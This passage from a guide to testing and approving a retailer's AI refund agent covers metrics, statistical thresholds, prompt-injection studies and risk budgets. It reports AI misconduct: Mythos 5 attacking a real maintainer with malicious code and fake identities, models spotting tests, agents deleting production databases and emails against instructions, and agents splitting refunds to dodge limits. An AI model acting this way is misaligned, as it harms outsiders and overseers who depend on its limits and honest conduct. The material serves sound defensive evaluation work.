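Task success has several definitions. In *Effective governance frameworks for AI agents*, an article on IBM's developer site, Prasad counts a conversational agent as successful if it resolves a query without human help, and a task-oriented agent if it carries out its instructions correctly. The refund agent is both. When it passes a $240 refund to a manager, as the policy requires, it fails as a conversational agent but succeeds as a task-oriented one. The retailer should use the task-oriented definition, because the other counts every correct handover as a failure. A low score may also result from an ambiguous policy, as it did in the airline tests.

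The retailer needs to count completed policy violations and blocked attempts separately. *Governance Best Practices*, an undated community guide, includes blocked attempts in its count of violations. In the Silva run, the model attempted a forbidden refund, but the policy engine stopped it and the shop lost nothing. Completed violations show how well the whole system works, while blocked attempts show how much the retailer depends on the engine and hint at what the agent might do where no engine checks it.

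Violations also differ in severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give each task with a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high harm. To get a safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those tasks, then subtract the result from one. An agent that does slight harm in 4% of tasks and an agent that does serious harm in 1% both score 0.99, so a reviewer should ask for both the share and the average weight. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic.

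The rate of wrongful denials depends on the denominator. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test customers are entitled to a refund, and the agent refuses 45 of them along with the 100 who aren't. It has wrongly refused 5% of the entitled customers, but 31% of its refusals are wrong. The first rate is more useful for a threshold because it doesn't change with the number of ineligible requests in the test. Measuring it requires test cases in which the managers have agreed beforehand that the customer should be paid.

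The escalation rate is the share of conversations the agent passes to a person. A sudden rise may mean the agent has become less able to handle requests, or that customers have started returning more expensive goods. A fall can also be a bad sign, for example if the agent has begun splitting large refunds to stay under $200.

The reversal rate is the share of the agent's actions that staff later undo, so it is only meaningful if staff check those actions. Nobody at the retailer reviews refunds of $200 or less, so their reversal rate would be close to zero even if many were wrong. Before launch, the retailer can use what *Governance Best Practices* calls shadow mode, in which the agent recommends a decision, a person makes the real one, and software records the differences.

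Code can check some of these measures, for example by comparing each payment with the order. Others, such as whether the agent explained a refusal properly, often rely on a second language model as a judge. Sanjeed recommends testing the judge on examples that an expert has labelled, and asking it for a pass or fail instead of a score from 1 to 5. When failures are rare, small error rates in a judge can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of good conversations. It will report about 29 violations, nearly three times the true number.

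### Where thresholds come from

Prasad writes that, "according to industry standards", agents that perform well typically complete more than 75% of their tasks. He cites no standard or study for the figure, and he doesn't say what happens in the remaining 25%, which matters more. If the refund agent passes those cases to staff, the retailer saves less than it hoped, but if the agent pays the wrong amount in all of them, it would make 2,500 wrong payments in 10,000 conversations.

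Other published numbers are also weakly supported. Sanjeed gives the example of an alert when more than 2% of messages trigger the filter for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but tells readers to set their own numbers based on past results and their tolerance for risk. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, practitioners use their judgement to set failure thresholds for each project.

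In some older fields, people start from the harm they can tolerate and derive an acceptable failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The retailer can do the same on a smaller scale. If it expects 10,000 conversations a month, can tolerate $2,000 in mistaken refunds over that month and loses $80 on an average mistake, it can afford 25 mistakes, or a failure rate of 0.25%. Its own staff's error rate would be another sensible reference point. The retailer could estimate that rate by having a second person decide a sample of old cases again. Neither method works well for leaked addresses, because the customers bear most of that harm and it has no obvious price.

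### What 300 clean runs prove

A threshold of 0.25% takes a lot of testing to confirm. Suppose the agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 runs without a failure about once in 20 attempts, so the test rules out such an agent with only about 95% confidence.

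| Runs with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 |

The agent's true failure rate may well be far below the bound. But the retailer needs about 1,200 clean runs to support its threshold of 0.25%, and 3,000 to support its threshold of one policy violation in 1,000 conversations. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by $n$, or 1.6% for 300 runs. The retailer would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%.

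A set of 300 runs without a failure is weaker evidence if developers got it by fixing the prompt after each failure and repeating the test. If a developer tries ten versions of the agent that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The retailer can avoid this by keeping a separate set of cases that developers never see and running it only on the version it wants to approve.

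Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 test cases, repeated ten times each. If the outcome depends mostly on the case, the repeats add almost nothing, and the retailer effectively has 30 observations and an upper bound of 10%. If the outcome depends mostly on chance, the bound is close to 1%. With no failures, the retailer can't tell which is true, so it is safer to run 300 different cases.

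### Right once and right every time

Repeated runs do answer another question, which is whether a customer with the same problem gets the same treatment each time. An agent that is right 96% of the time on one try is right eight times running only about 72% of the time, since $0.96^8 \approx 0.72$. This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard and every try is independent. If tasks differ in difficulty, the same average can hide very different agents:

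| How the agent does on different tasks | Right on one try | Right eight times running on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 96% on every task | 96% | 72% |
| 100% on half of them, 92% on the other half | 96% | 76% |
| Always right on 96% of them, always wrong on 4% | 96% | 96% |

The result for eight tries is the average of $p_t^8$ over all tasks, where $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$. It is never lower than the eighth power of the average success rate, so an agent with a 96% average scores at least 72% on eight tries. The result rises as the agent's failures become more concentrated on certain tasks.

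The retail runs by Uddin and colleagues follow this pattern. Overall, 61% of the runs succeeded. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, about 14% of tasks would have had four successes in a row, roughly half the actual figure.

An agent that always fails on the same few tasks is easier to manage, because the retailer can find those tasks and send them to staff. If it always mishandles kettles under guarantee, a rule can send kettle queries to a person. Customers as a group benefit from this consistency only if somebody acts on it. If eight customers arrive with randomly chosen problems, each of the three agents in the table has a 72% chance of answering all eight correctly.

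*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four similar questions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The estimated chance of getting a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions, averaged 85.8%.

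The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91.5%, so the model's failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Its score fell to 92.4% when it also had to answer three variants of each question correctly. Small changes to a question exposed more failures than repeating it did. This is a reason to test the refund agent on several versions of each case, with different names, amounts and wording.

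The same data show that lowering reasoning effort can reduce consistency more than average accuracy. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score fell by about 3 points, to 94.9%, while its score for whole families fell by 18, to 74.3%. The effort setting therefore belongs in the record of what the security team approved.

These scores don't predict how often a refund agent will fail. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, gave the models no tools and asked for only one reply. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, which matters to the retailer only if customers send photos of damaged goods. Individual human raters were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions.

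### What the tests reach

A large number of runs can still miss important situations. Suppose the retailer divides its tests by outcome (the agent pays, the agent refuses, a manager approves, a manager refuses or no manager answers) and by the customer's message (clear, incomplete or misleading). That gives 15 combinations, so 300 runs spread evenly give 20 runs for each. If none of the 300 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for that mix as a whole but about 14% for any single combination. A retailer that worries most about misleading messages at night, when no manager answers, needs many more runs of that kind.

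*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Traditional measures count the lines of code the tests execute, but they don't capture which tools the agent chose or in what order. Several groups have proposed measures that capture both.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) maps an agent system and measures how much of the map the tests reach. One example is an airline's customer service system, with one agent that directs customers, one that answers questions and one that changes seats. The map lists these three agents, two permitted uses of tools, four forbidden ones and four handovers between agents, for a total of 13 things to test. A forbidden use counts as tested only if something visible happens, such as a logged refusal, so a run in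 which the agent never tries the tool doesn't count.

They also wrote messages meant to tempt agents into using forbidden tools, and 23 of 248 such probes (9%) led to an attempt. They ran each probe set only once, with the small and now old model GPT-4.1 mini, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful for checking that nobody has quietly removed a restriction. On its own, the method would be too coarse for the refund agent, because one ordinary conversation can use all three tools and reach full tool coverage.

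*AgentAssay* measures five kinds of coverage, including the share of tools and the share of intended models that the tests have used. It combines the five shares into one score by taking their geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product. If four shares are 100% and the fifth is 10%, an ordinary average would be 82%, but the geometric mean is 63%. If any share is zero, the score is zero. This makes a neglected area easier to notice, but the reviewer still has to check the separate shares to identify it.

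Tests should also include things going wrong around the agent. Rabanser and colleagues measure how much accuracy drops when tools fail, when data arrives in a different format and when users phrase a request differently. The retailer's payment system is the obvious place to try this. If it takes too long to confirm a $150 refund, the agent may assume the refund failed and request it again.

The harness needs conventional software tests too. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the parts of ten widely used open-source agents' harnesses that depend on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs the tool. On average, existing tests executed only 44% of the lines in this code, with a range of 5% to 93%, and caught 34% of the faults that the researchers deliberately inserted. The researchers' test generator then found 122 bugs in these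 agents, 88 of them previously unknown. The retailer can ask its developers for the same coverage figure. These tests avoid the expense of calling the model because a script can supply its output.

Public benchmarks of agent safety are a weak substitute for the retailer's own tests. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from three benchmarks and added them to an agent's instructions, so that the agent no longer failed the benchmarks' cases. They then had a language model invent new cases involving the same tools. The agent still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of them, as judged by another model. The main experiments used small models from 2024, so a current agent would probably do better, but the kinds of failure still seem plausible. In one, a search returns several matches and the agent picks one without asking, which at the retailer could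 mean refunding the wrong customer named Chen Silva.

### Attackers who adapt

Tests with planted instructions need a different approach, because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed set of attacks and then with up to 64 attempts per task that changed in response to the agent. The last column covers attacks meant to make the agent change something rather than give a false answer.

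| Model | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds | Adapted attack changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally safe against fixed attacks, but against adapted attacks Kimi K2 is about three times as likely to take a harmful action. Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) concludes that the problem remains unsolved and that models resist fewer attacks when a more capable model writes them. A test report should therefore state which model wrote the attacks and how many attempts it had.

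The retailer's threshold of "at most 1%" for injected instructions omits the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 64 attempts has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold should read something like "at most 1% of tasks, with 64 adapted attempts at each".

The choice of defence also affects the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks broke most of the defences it tested. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups, developing new attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, which allowed no leaks in 15,000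 attacks.

The 3/n rule doesn't really apply to these 15,000 clean runs, so they don't establish that the leak rate is below 1 in 5,000. The attacker built each attack on earlier ones, so the attacks weren't independent, and next year's attackers won't draw their ideas from the same source. The result is good evidence that this filter withstood this attacker, but it doesn't give the retailer a failure rate to multiply by its number of customers.

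*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls from outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adapted attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, so adapting didn't help the attacker. The test used only one handwritten attack template, and the paper calls the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive but not conclusive. The result is still consistent with the case for enforcing rules outside the model.

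For the refund agent, the attacker should know the rules and have specific goals, such as getting more than $200 from one order, sending a refund to another card or obtaining a stranger's address. As with policy violations, the retailer should count blocked attempts separately from actions that take effect. If the agent often agrees to reveal addresses and only the engine stops it, fixing any gap in the email rule becomes urgent.

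### When tests don't match live behaviour

The simplest reason live results may differ from test results is a different mix of cases. Suppose the agent handles 90% of ordinary returns correctly but only 50% of disputes. A test with equal numbers of each would give 70% correct overall. If disputes make up 5% of live requests and the rest are ordinary returns, the live figure will be 88%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that decisions to deploy an agent can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The retailer can correct for the mix by reporting each type of case separately and weighting each result by that type's share of live requests.

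A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a version of this in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was running seven models through a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs in total.

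In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases people's care had only narrowly prevented it. AISI also found that some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, though the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

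Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code, gave it simulated tools, and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With all 16, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run. When the notes also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

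This is a warning against testing an agent by asking it questions. The refund agent might explain the $200 rule perfectly and still break it halfway through a long, difficult conversation. The evidence comes from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that it extends to other work. Even so, a retailer loses little by testing the agent's actions instead of its answers.

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 0% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Newer Anthropic models attacked less but more often suspected that the scenario was a test of their conduct, so the researchers can't tell whether the models have improved or have become better at spotting tests. Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model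 that treats the scenario as fake may take risks that it would avoid in live use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

Nobody has shown that a refund agent would behave better if it detected a test, but the retailer can easily make its tests harder to recognise. It can use old customer messages with the personal details replaced, which look like ordinary work, rather than invented customers called "Test User 1" with round-number orders, which are easy to spot. Shadow mode uses real requests. After launch, employees can act as mystery shoppers, using dummy accounts and orders in the live system.

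Realistic tests must also be unable to reach real people. In four other cybersecurity tests that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. The retailer could make the same mistake by leaving its test agent connected to the real mail server. Before the first run, somebody should try to send an email and a payment from the test machine and confirm that neither arrives.

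## How much risk is left, who accepts it, and for how long?

The refund agent will still do some harm, however good its rules and tests are. Neither NIST's definition of this residual risk nor the EU's AI Act gives a formula for it. A rough estimate is still useful because it shows the retailer which improvement would prevent the most harm.

### A simple estimate

Suppose the agent completes $n$ runs, and a share $p$ of them contain a harmful proposal, such as a refund that the managers would not want to pay. The policy engine checks a share $c$ of these proposals and decides a share $q$ of the checked ones correctly. The expected number of harmful actions is then

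$$H = n\,p\,(1 - c\,q).$$

The following numbers are invented. Over 20,000 runs, about two months of conversations for the retailer, one run in 2,000 contains a harmful proposal, for a total of ten. The engine checks nine of them and refuses 80% of those, or 7.2 on average. The other 2.8 take effect, 1.0 because it never reached the engine and 1.8 because the engine wrongly allowed them.

| Harmful proposals checked | Checked proposals decided correctly | Expected harmful actions |
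|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 100% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.45 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.5 |

With these inputs, better decisions prevent more harm than complete coverage does, which is a reason to spend time fixing badly written rules. The order would reverse if the engine checked only half of the harmful proposals, letting 6.0 through. Checking all of them would reduce that to 2.0, while raising the share of correct decisions to 95% would reduce it only to 5.25.

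The actual number of harmful actions could also be well above or below the expected value of 2.8. If the actions were independent, the retailer would have about a 6% chance of seeing none in the two months and about a 7% chance of seeing six or more.

### Where the estimate breaks down

Both shares have to describe *harmful* proposals, but the figures a retailer already has usually describe all actions. Suppose the engine checks 90% of everything the agent does, but six of the ten harmful proposals are emails that no rule covers. The engine then checks only 40% of the harmful proposals, and 6.8 harmful actions get through. The share of correct decisions can mislead even more. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, an engine that allows everything decides 99.95% of requests correctly and stops none of the harm. So the retailer has to measure both shares on a set of deliberately harmful requests.

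The rate of harmful proposals is uncertain too. If the retailer has seen none in 300 test runs, it can rule out only rates above about 1%. At 1%, the same controls would let through 56 harmful actions in 20,000 runs. The retailer would need about 6,000 runs without a harmful proposal to support the assumed rate of one in 2,000.

Failures also cluster around specific hazards. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported agent incidents offline. They paired each replication with a copy that lacked only the hazard blamed for the incident, such as a test suite connected to a live database. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

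An average rate of one in 2,000 could therefore mean that one conversation in 500 contains a hazard and the agent fails in a quarter of those. Suppose the hazard is a payment system that confirms refunds too slowly, which can lead the agent to request them again. In a normal two months, slow confirmations affect 40 scattered conversations. But if the payment system is slow for a whole afternoon, 100 customers may be affected, and the agent would propose 25 duplicate refunds that day. The engine's mistakes cluster in the same way. An engine that decides 80% of cases correctly may always refuse four kinds of harmful request and always allow a fifth. If the fifth kind is the duplicate refund, the engine will allow all 25.

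The formula also weights all harmful actions equally. Suppose seven of the ten proposals are excess refunds and three are emails that would send a customer's address to a stranger. The engine checks all seven refunds and two of the emails, so the totals are unchanged. The retailer loses $80 on each excess refund and assumes a leaked address would cost it $2,000.

| | Excess refunds | Leaked addresses | All harmful actions | Expected cost |
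|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current controls | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | $2,912 |
| Everything checked | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | $1,312 |
| 95% decided correctly | 0.35 | 1.1 | 1.45 | $2,228 |

Better decisions still prevent more harmful actions, but checking every email now saves more money, so a retailer that compared only the number of harmful actions prevented would choose the wrong project.

This table leaves out what is probably the most important loss, an attacker getting the whole order database out through the agent. If the chance of that over the same two months is one in 1,000, and the retailer puts the cost at $5 million, the expected cost is $5,000, more than everything in the table combined. No test can confirm that probability, since it amounts to one event in 20 million runs. The retailer can do more to reduce the size of this loss than its probability, for example by giving the agent a credential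 that opens only the current customer's orders.

### Risk budgets and other formulas

*Belief at Risk* (2026) uses nearly the same arithmetic. It multiplies the risk before controls by $1 - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the effectiveness of the controls, and adds up the results across categories such as privacy and cybersecurity. The retailer's $\kappa$ would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A single effectiveness figure is easier to estimate by comparing incidents before and after a control was added, but the retailer can't tell from it whether to improve coverage or the rules.

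Kaptein and colleagues set a limit for all of a company's agents together. Each task ends with a violation score $v_T$, meant as the probability that it broke a policy, and the company keeps the expected sum below a risk budget $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum v_T\Bigr] \le B.$$

Within that budget, the engine should let the agents do as much useful work as possible. Without this second aim, an engine could meet any budget by blocking every task. In the paper's example, $B = 0.1$ means the company tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment.

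How strict that is depends on how many tasks are running. If the retailer has five conversations open at a time, each may have a 2% chance of a violation, which comes to 400 violations in 20,000 conversations. A budget per 1,000 completed tasks would be easier for a signer to interpret. The basic version also gives a wrong refund and a leaked address the same weight, although Kaptein and colleagues say that different weights are easy to add. They don't specify which tasks the engine should end when the budget runs out.

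The larger obstacle is that today's scores are severity ratings, not probabilities. Converting them requires a large set of recorded runs with the real violations marked, and Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem of their framework. Other proposals have the same difficulty. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) uses expert-assigned values and leaves measurement to future work. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, would allow an action only if the evidence that the agent can handle it exceeds the estimated hidden risk plus a safety margin. They have not yet tested the method on data.

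*CENTRY* (2026) divides a risk budget among data, hardware and models, and points out that unused budget in one part can hide an excess in another when only the total is checked. At the retailer, low refund losses in one month could keep the total within budget even if extra addresses leaked. Separate limits for money and personal data would prevent that.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) replaces the limit on average loss with a reserve that runs down. Before each action with an outside effect, the system makes a cautious estimate of the possible loss and charges it to the reserve. If the remaining reserve can't cover the charge, the action doesn't go ahead, and the system chooses a safer one or asks a person. With a $5,000 daily reserve and a charge equal to the full refund, the refund agent could pay 25 refunds of $200 before having to pass cases to staff. Unlike a limit on the average,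 this limits the loss on a bad day. The charge for a leaked address would still be a guess.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes human review only when the expected loss justifies the cost. If a manager's check costs $4 and 1% of $240 refunds are wrong, the expected loss is $2.40 per refund, so the check isn't worth it. At 2%, the expected loss is $4.80 and the check is worthwhile. The paper also distinguishes transferring a loss from preventing one. If an agent gave an address to a stranger, an insurance payout would reimburse the retailer but wouldn't undo the disclosure.

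Insurers don't yet know how often agents fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calculates expected loss as severity times probability times usage. According to the paper, the industry still has to develop tables of past loss frequencies, and industry averages would hide large differences between systems built on the same model. For now, the paper proposes estimating severity from attacks by testers and probability from performance tests, the same sources the retailer has.

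This gives some support to the view that such numbers do more harm than good. A team that wants its agent approved can change "one in 2,000" to "one in 5,000", and the estimate falls from 2.8 to 1.1 even though the agent hasn't changed. Kovrr's *Who Signs Off Before the Agent Ships* (2026), a post by a vendor of AI governance software, argues that an approval process built on assessments turns into a negotiation, which the reviewer loses for lack of time. It favors asking for facts that anyone can check.

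*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) lets risk estimates be used to rank permitted actions and select which ones a person reviews, but never to authorise an action that breaks a policy. This middle position seems right for the retailer. The 2.8 figure is good enough to compare two improvements, but not to justify dropping the $200 limit. A signer should see it as a range with its sources, next to the worst case.

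### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 add

Public incident records can't supply the missing failure rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 events that came to light between 2022 and September 2026. An agent built on generative AI acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) caused real harm. The 24% mostly reflects how events become public. Across all 487 events, 179 of the 202 real-world attacks and accidental failures involved real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, so Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates. The data on financial losses was too sparse to analyse.

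Incident records rarely include near misses. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals for their coding agents on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company recorded no security incident, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting a table that mattered.

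News reports also need checking. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they gathered. They found one headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's investigation had blamed human error.

The records are more useful for showing how harm happens. In 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, there was no attacker, and the agent ran into an ordinary hazard while doing its task. The true proportion is uncertain because companies may be less willing to publicise successful attacks. Even so, a retailer that tests only for planted instructions would miss the causes of most of the recorded harm.

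*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three deletions of production databases. The third column below is an inference from those accounts.

| Incident | What the agent did | Control that was missing | What saved the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a customer's database during a declared freeze on changes | An enforced block on changes to live data | The platform's rollback |
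| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran a command that destroys infrastructure, using an outdated record of what existed | Approval for destructive commands, and backups beyond the agent's reach | A copy held internally by AWS |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Found an overly powerful credential in an unrelated file and deleted the database with its backups | A credential limited to the task | The hosting provider's own backups |

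In all three cases, instructions failed to prevent the deletion, and the data survived only because of a layer that the agent couldn't reach. The severity depended less on the agent's mistake than on whether someone else had a copy. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be a payment provider that can reverse a refund for a few days, but no one can reverse an email containing a customer's address.

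Wang and colleagues' replication of the Replit case supports the diagnosis. When the project's tests used the production database, current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the data survived in all 15 sessions. Across the replications that tested defences taken from the incident reports, the five models caused no harm once a user had to confirm the action or software tracked where data flowed. A warning attached to the tool's output also helped if it described the hazard and its consequence. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, most of the harm still occurred. The retailer's refund tool could return "this order already has a refund, and a second one will pay the customer twice" instead of a bare status code.

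An agent can also lose an instruction to wait for approval. The agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it not to act until she approved. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she attributed the deletions to the agent summarising its conversation history and dropping her instruction. A harness that stored her consent as a separate record would have shown each unapproved deletion as a violation, provided the agent deleted emails through a dedicated tool. If it had used a general command line, an approval for the command would not have shown which emails it would delete.

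### The hijacked tool at Binance

The largest loss involving a company's own AI tool came from a deliberate attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Binance's account, as reported in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), an engineer downloaded malicious code onto a work computer during a fake job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool from that computer to take over the machines of two colleagues, one of which held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own code, which started the theft.

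Binance hasn't said which control on the AI tool was missing. It has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool let one engineer's account reach other people's machines without a further check. The deployment token was a separate weakness. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. He considers an over-broad deployment permission one of the conventional elements.

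It's unclear whether the tool was an agent in the sense used here, and we can't estimate how often this happens from one theft. The retailer can still use the theft as a worst case to check against. Staff at the returns desk can presumably instruct the refund agent or approve its requests. If an attacker takes over one of their computers, the agent's limits should still apply, and one employee's account should not be enough to approve large refunds all night.

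### Who may accept, refuse or attach conditions

Kovrr mainly argues that approval processes fail more often because reviewers lack the authority to stop a launch than because they lack evidence. Its test is whether the process has ever refused anything. A process that lets reviewers record concerns but not stop a launch is only a review. Kovrr offers no data to support its argument, and it sells software for recording owners and approvals. A perfect pass rate could also mean that teams fix problems before they apply. But the question is easy to ask, and a reviewer who can't name any delayed launch should find out why.

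Kovrr would have the security team report what it found and the owner of the business process make the decision and answer for the outcome. At the retailer, that owner would be the head of returns. A committee may advise, but one person has to sign. The reasoning is partly political, since a security team that keeps blocking other departments' projects is eventually overruled. Signing also creates a record, so the named owner can't later dismiss the risk as a technical matter.

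This works well for mistaken refunds, which come out of the returns budget, but less well for leaked addresses. The head of returns gets the savings from the agent, while customers bear most of the harm from a leak, so someone who answers for customers' data should have to agree as well. The worst case is a better guide to how senior the signer must be than the expected cost. If the agent can pay out $5,000 a day and the retailer might take four days to notice a fault over a long weekend, the signer needs the authority to accept a $20,000 loss.

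The signer can accept the remaining risk, refuse it or attach conditions. A refusal is hardest to dismiss when the signer says what evidence is missing. A sponsor can dismiss "The agent seems risky" as an opinion. If the signer instead writes "Nobody has shown that the engine can refuse an email, so connect the email tool and repeat the test", the sponsor has a specific task to complete, and the signer has in effect promised to approve the agent once it is done.

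Kovrr asks for five such facts before launch:

- everything the agent can reach, item by item
- which of its actions someone can undo
- whose identity it acts under
- how long it takes to revoke its access, measured on this agent
- who sponsors it and what will trigger its retirement

The list gives a reviewer firm grounds to refuse approval. It can't replace the evidence about rules and tests, because none of its items shows whether the $200 rule means what the managers intended.

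The third option is approval with conditions, which Kovrr considers usually the right answer. The retailer might approve order lookups and refunds now but have staff send the emails until the missing rule is in place. Rozen wants each condition to have a remedy, a named owner and a review date, because conditions without them tend to become permanent.

A business may also overrule an objection, which Kovrr accepts if an accountable person signs the override and the company keeps the objection on file. Some objections should be exempt from override, because a head of returns can accept a financial loss on the company's behalf but can't waive a legal duty.

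To keep teams from avoiding a slow review, Kovrr proposes sorting agents by whether they can do something irreversible and whether they affect people outside the organisation. If neither is true, the agent gets a light check within a day. Both are true of the refund agent, so it goes through the full process.

### Releasing in stages

An approval can limit how much the agent does at first. Here is an invented schedule for the retailer, which has 10,000 conversations a month:

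| Stage | Conversations | Largest refund without a manager | Human checks afterwards | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | $50 | Every refund and email | 0.14 |
| Second month | 5,000 | $100 | One in ten | 0.7 |
| From the third month | 10,000 a month | $200 | A small random sample | 1.4 a month |

The last column uses the original estimate of 2.8 in 20,000 and leaves out the benefit of the lower limits. It shows that a first month with no harmful actions is likely even if nothing improves and the agent is several times worse than the retailer thinks. After 1,000 conversations with no harmful actions, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is 0.3%, about 20 times the estimated rate. The first stage is therefore more useful for limiting the loss than for proving that the agent is safe.

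The retailer can learn more from the same month by counting refused proposals, since under the model's assumptions the engine refuses more than twice as many harmful proposals as it lets through. The retailer should also pick the conversations at random. If it starts with the easiest returns, the results won't carry over to disputes.

Each stage needs a written condition for moving on and another for moving back, both agreed before the stage starts. Without them, the agent will probably advance because the scheduled date has arrived and nobody has complained.

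### When the approval runs out

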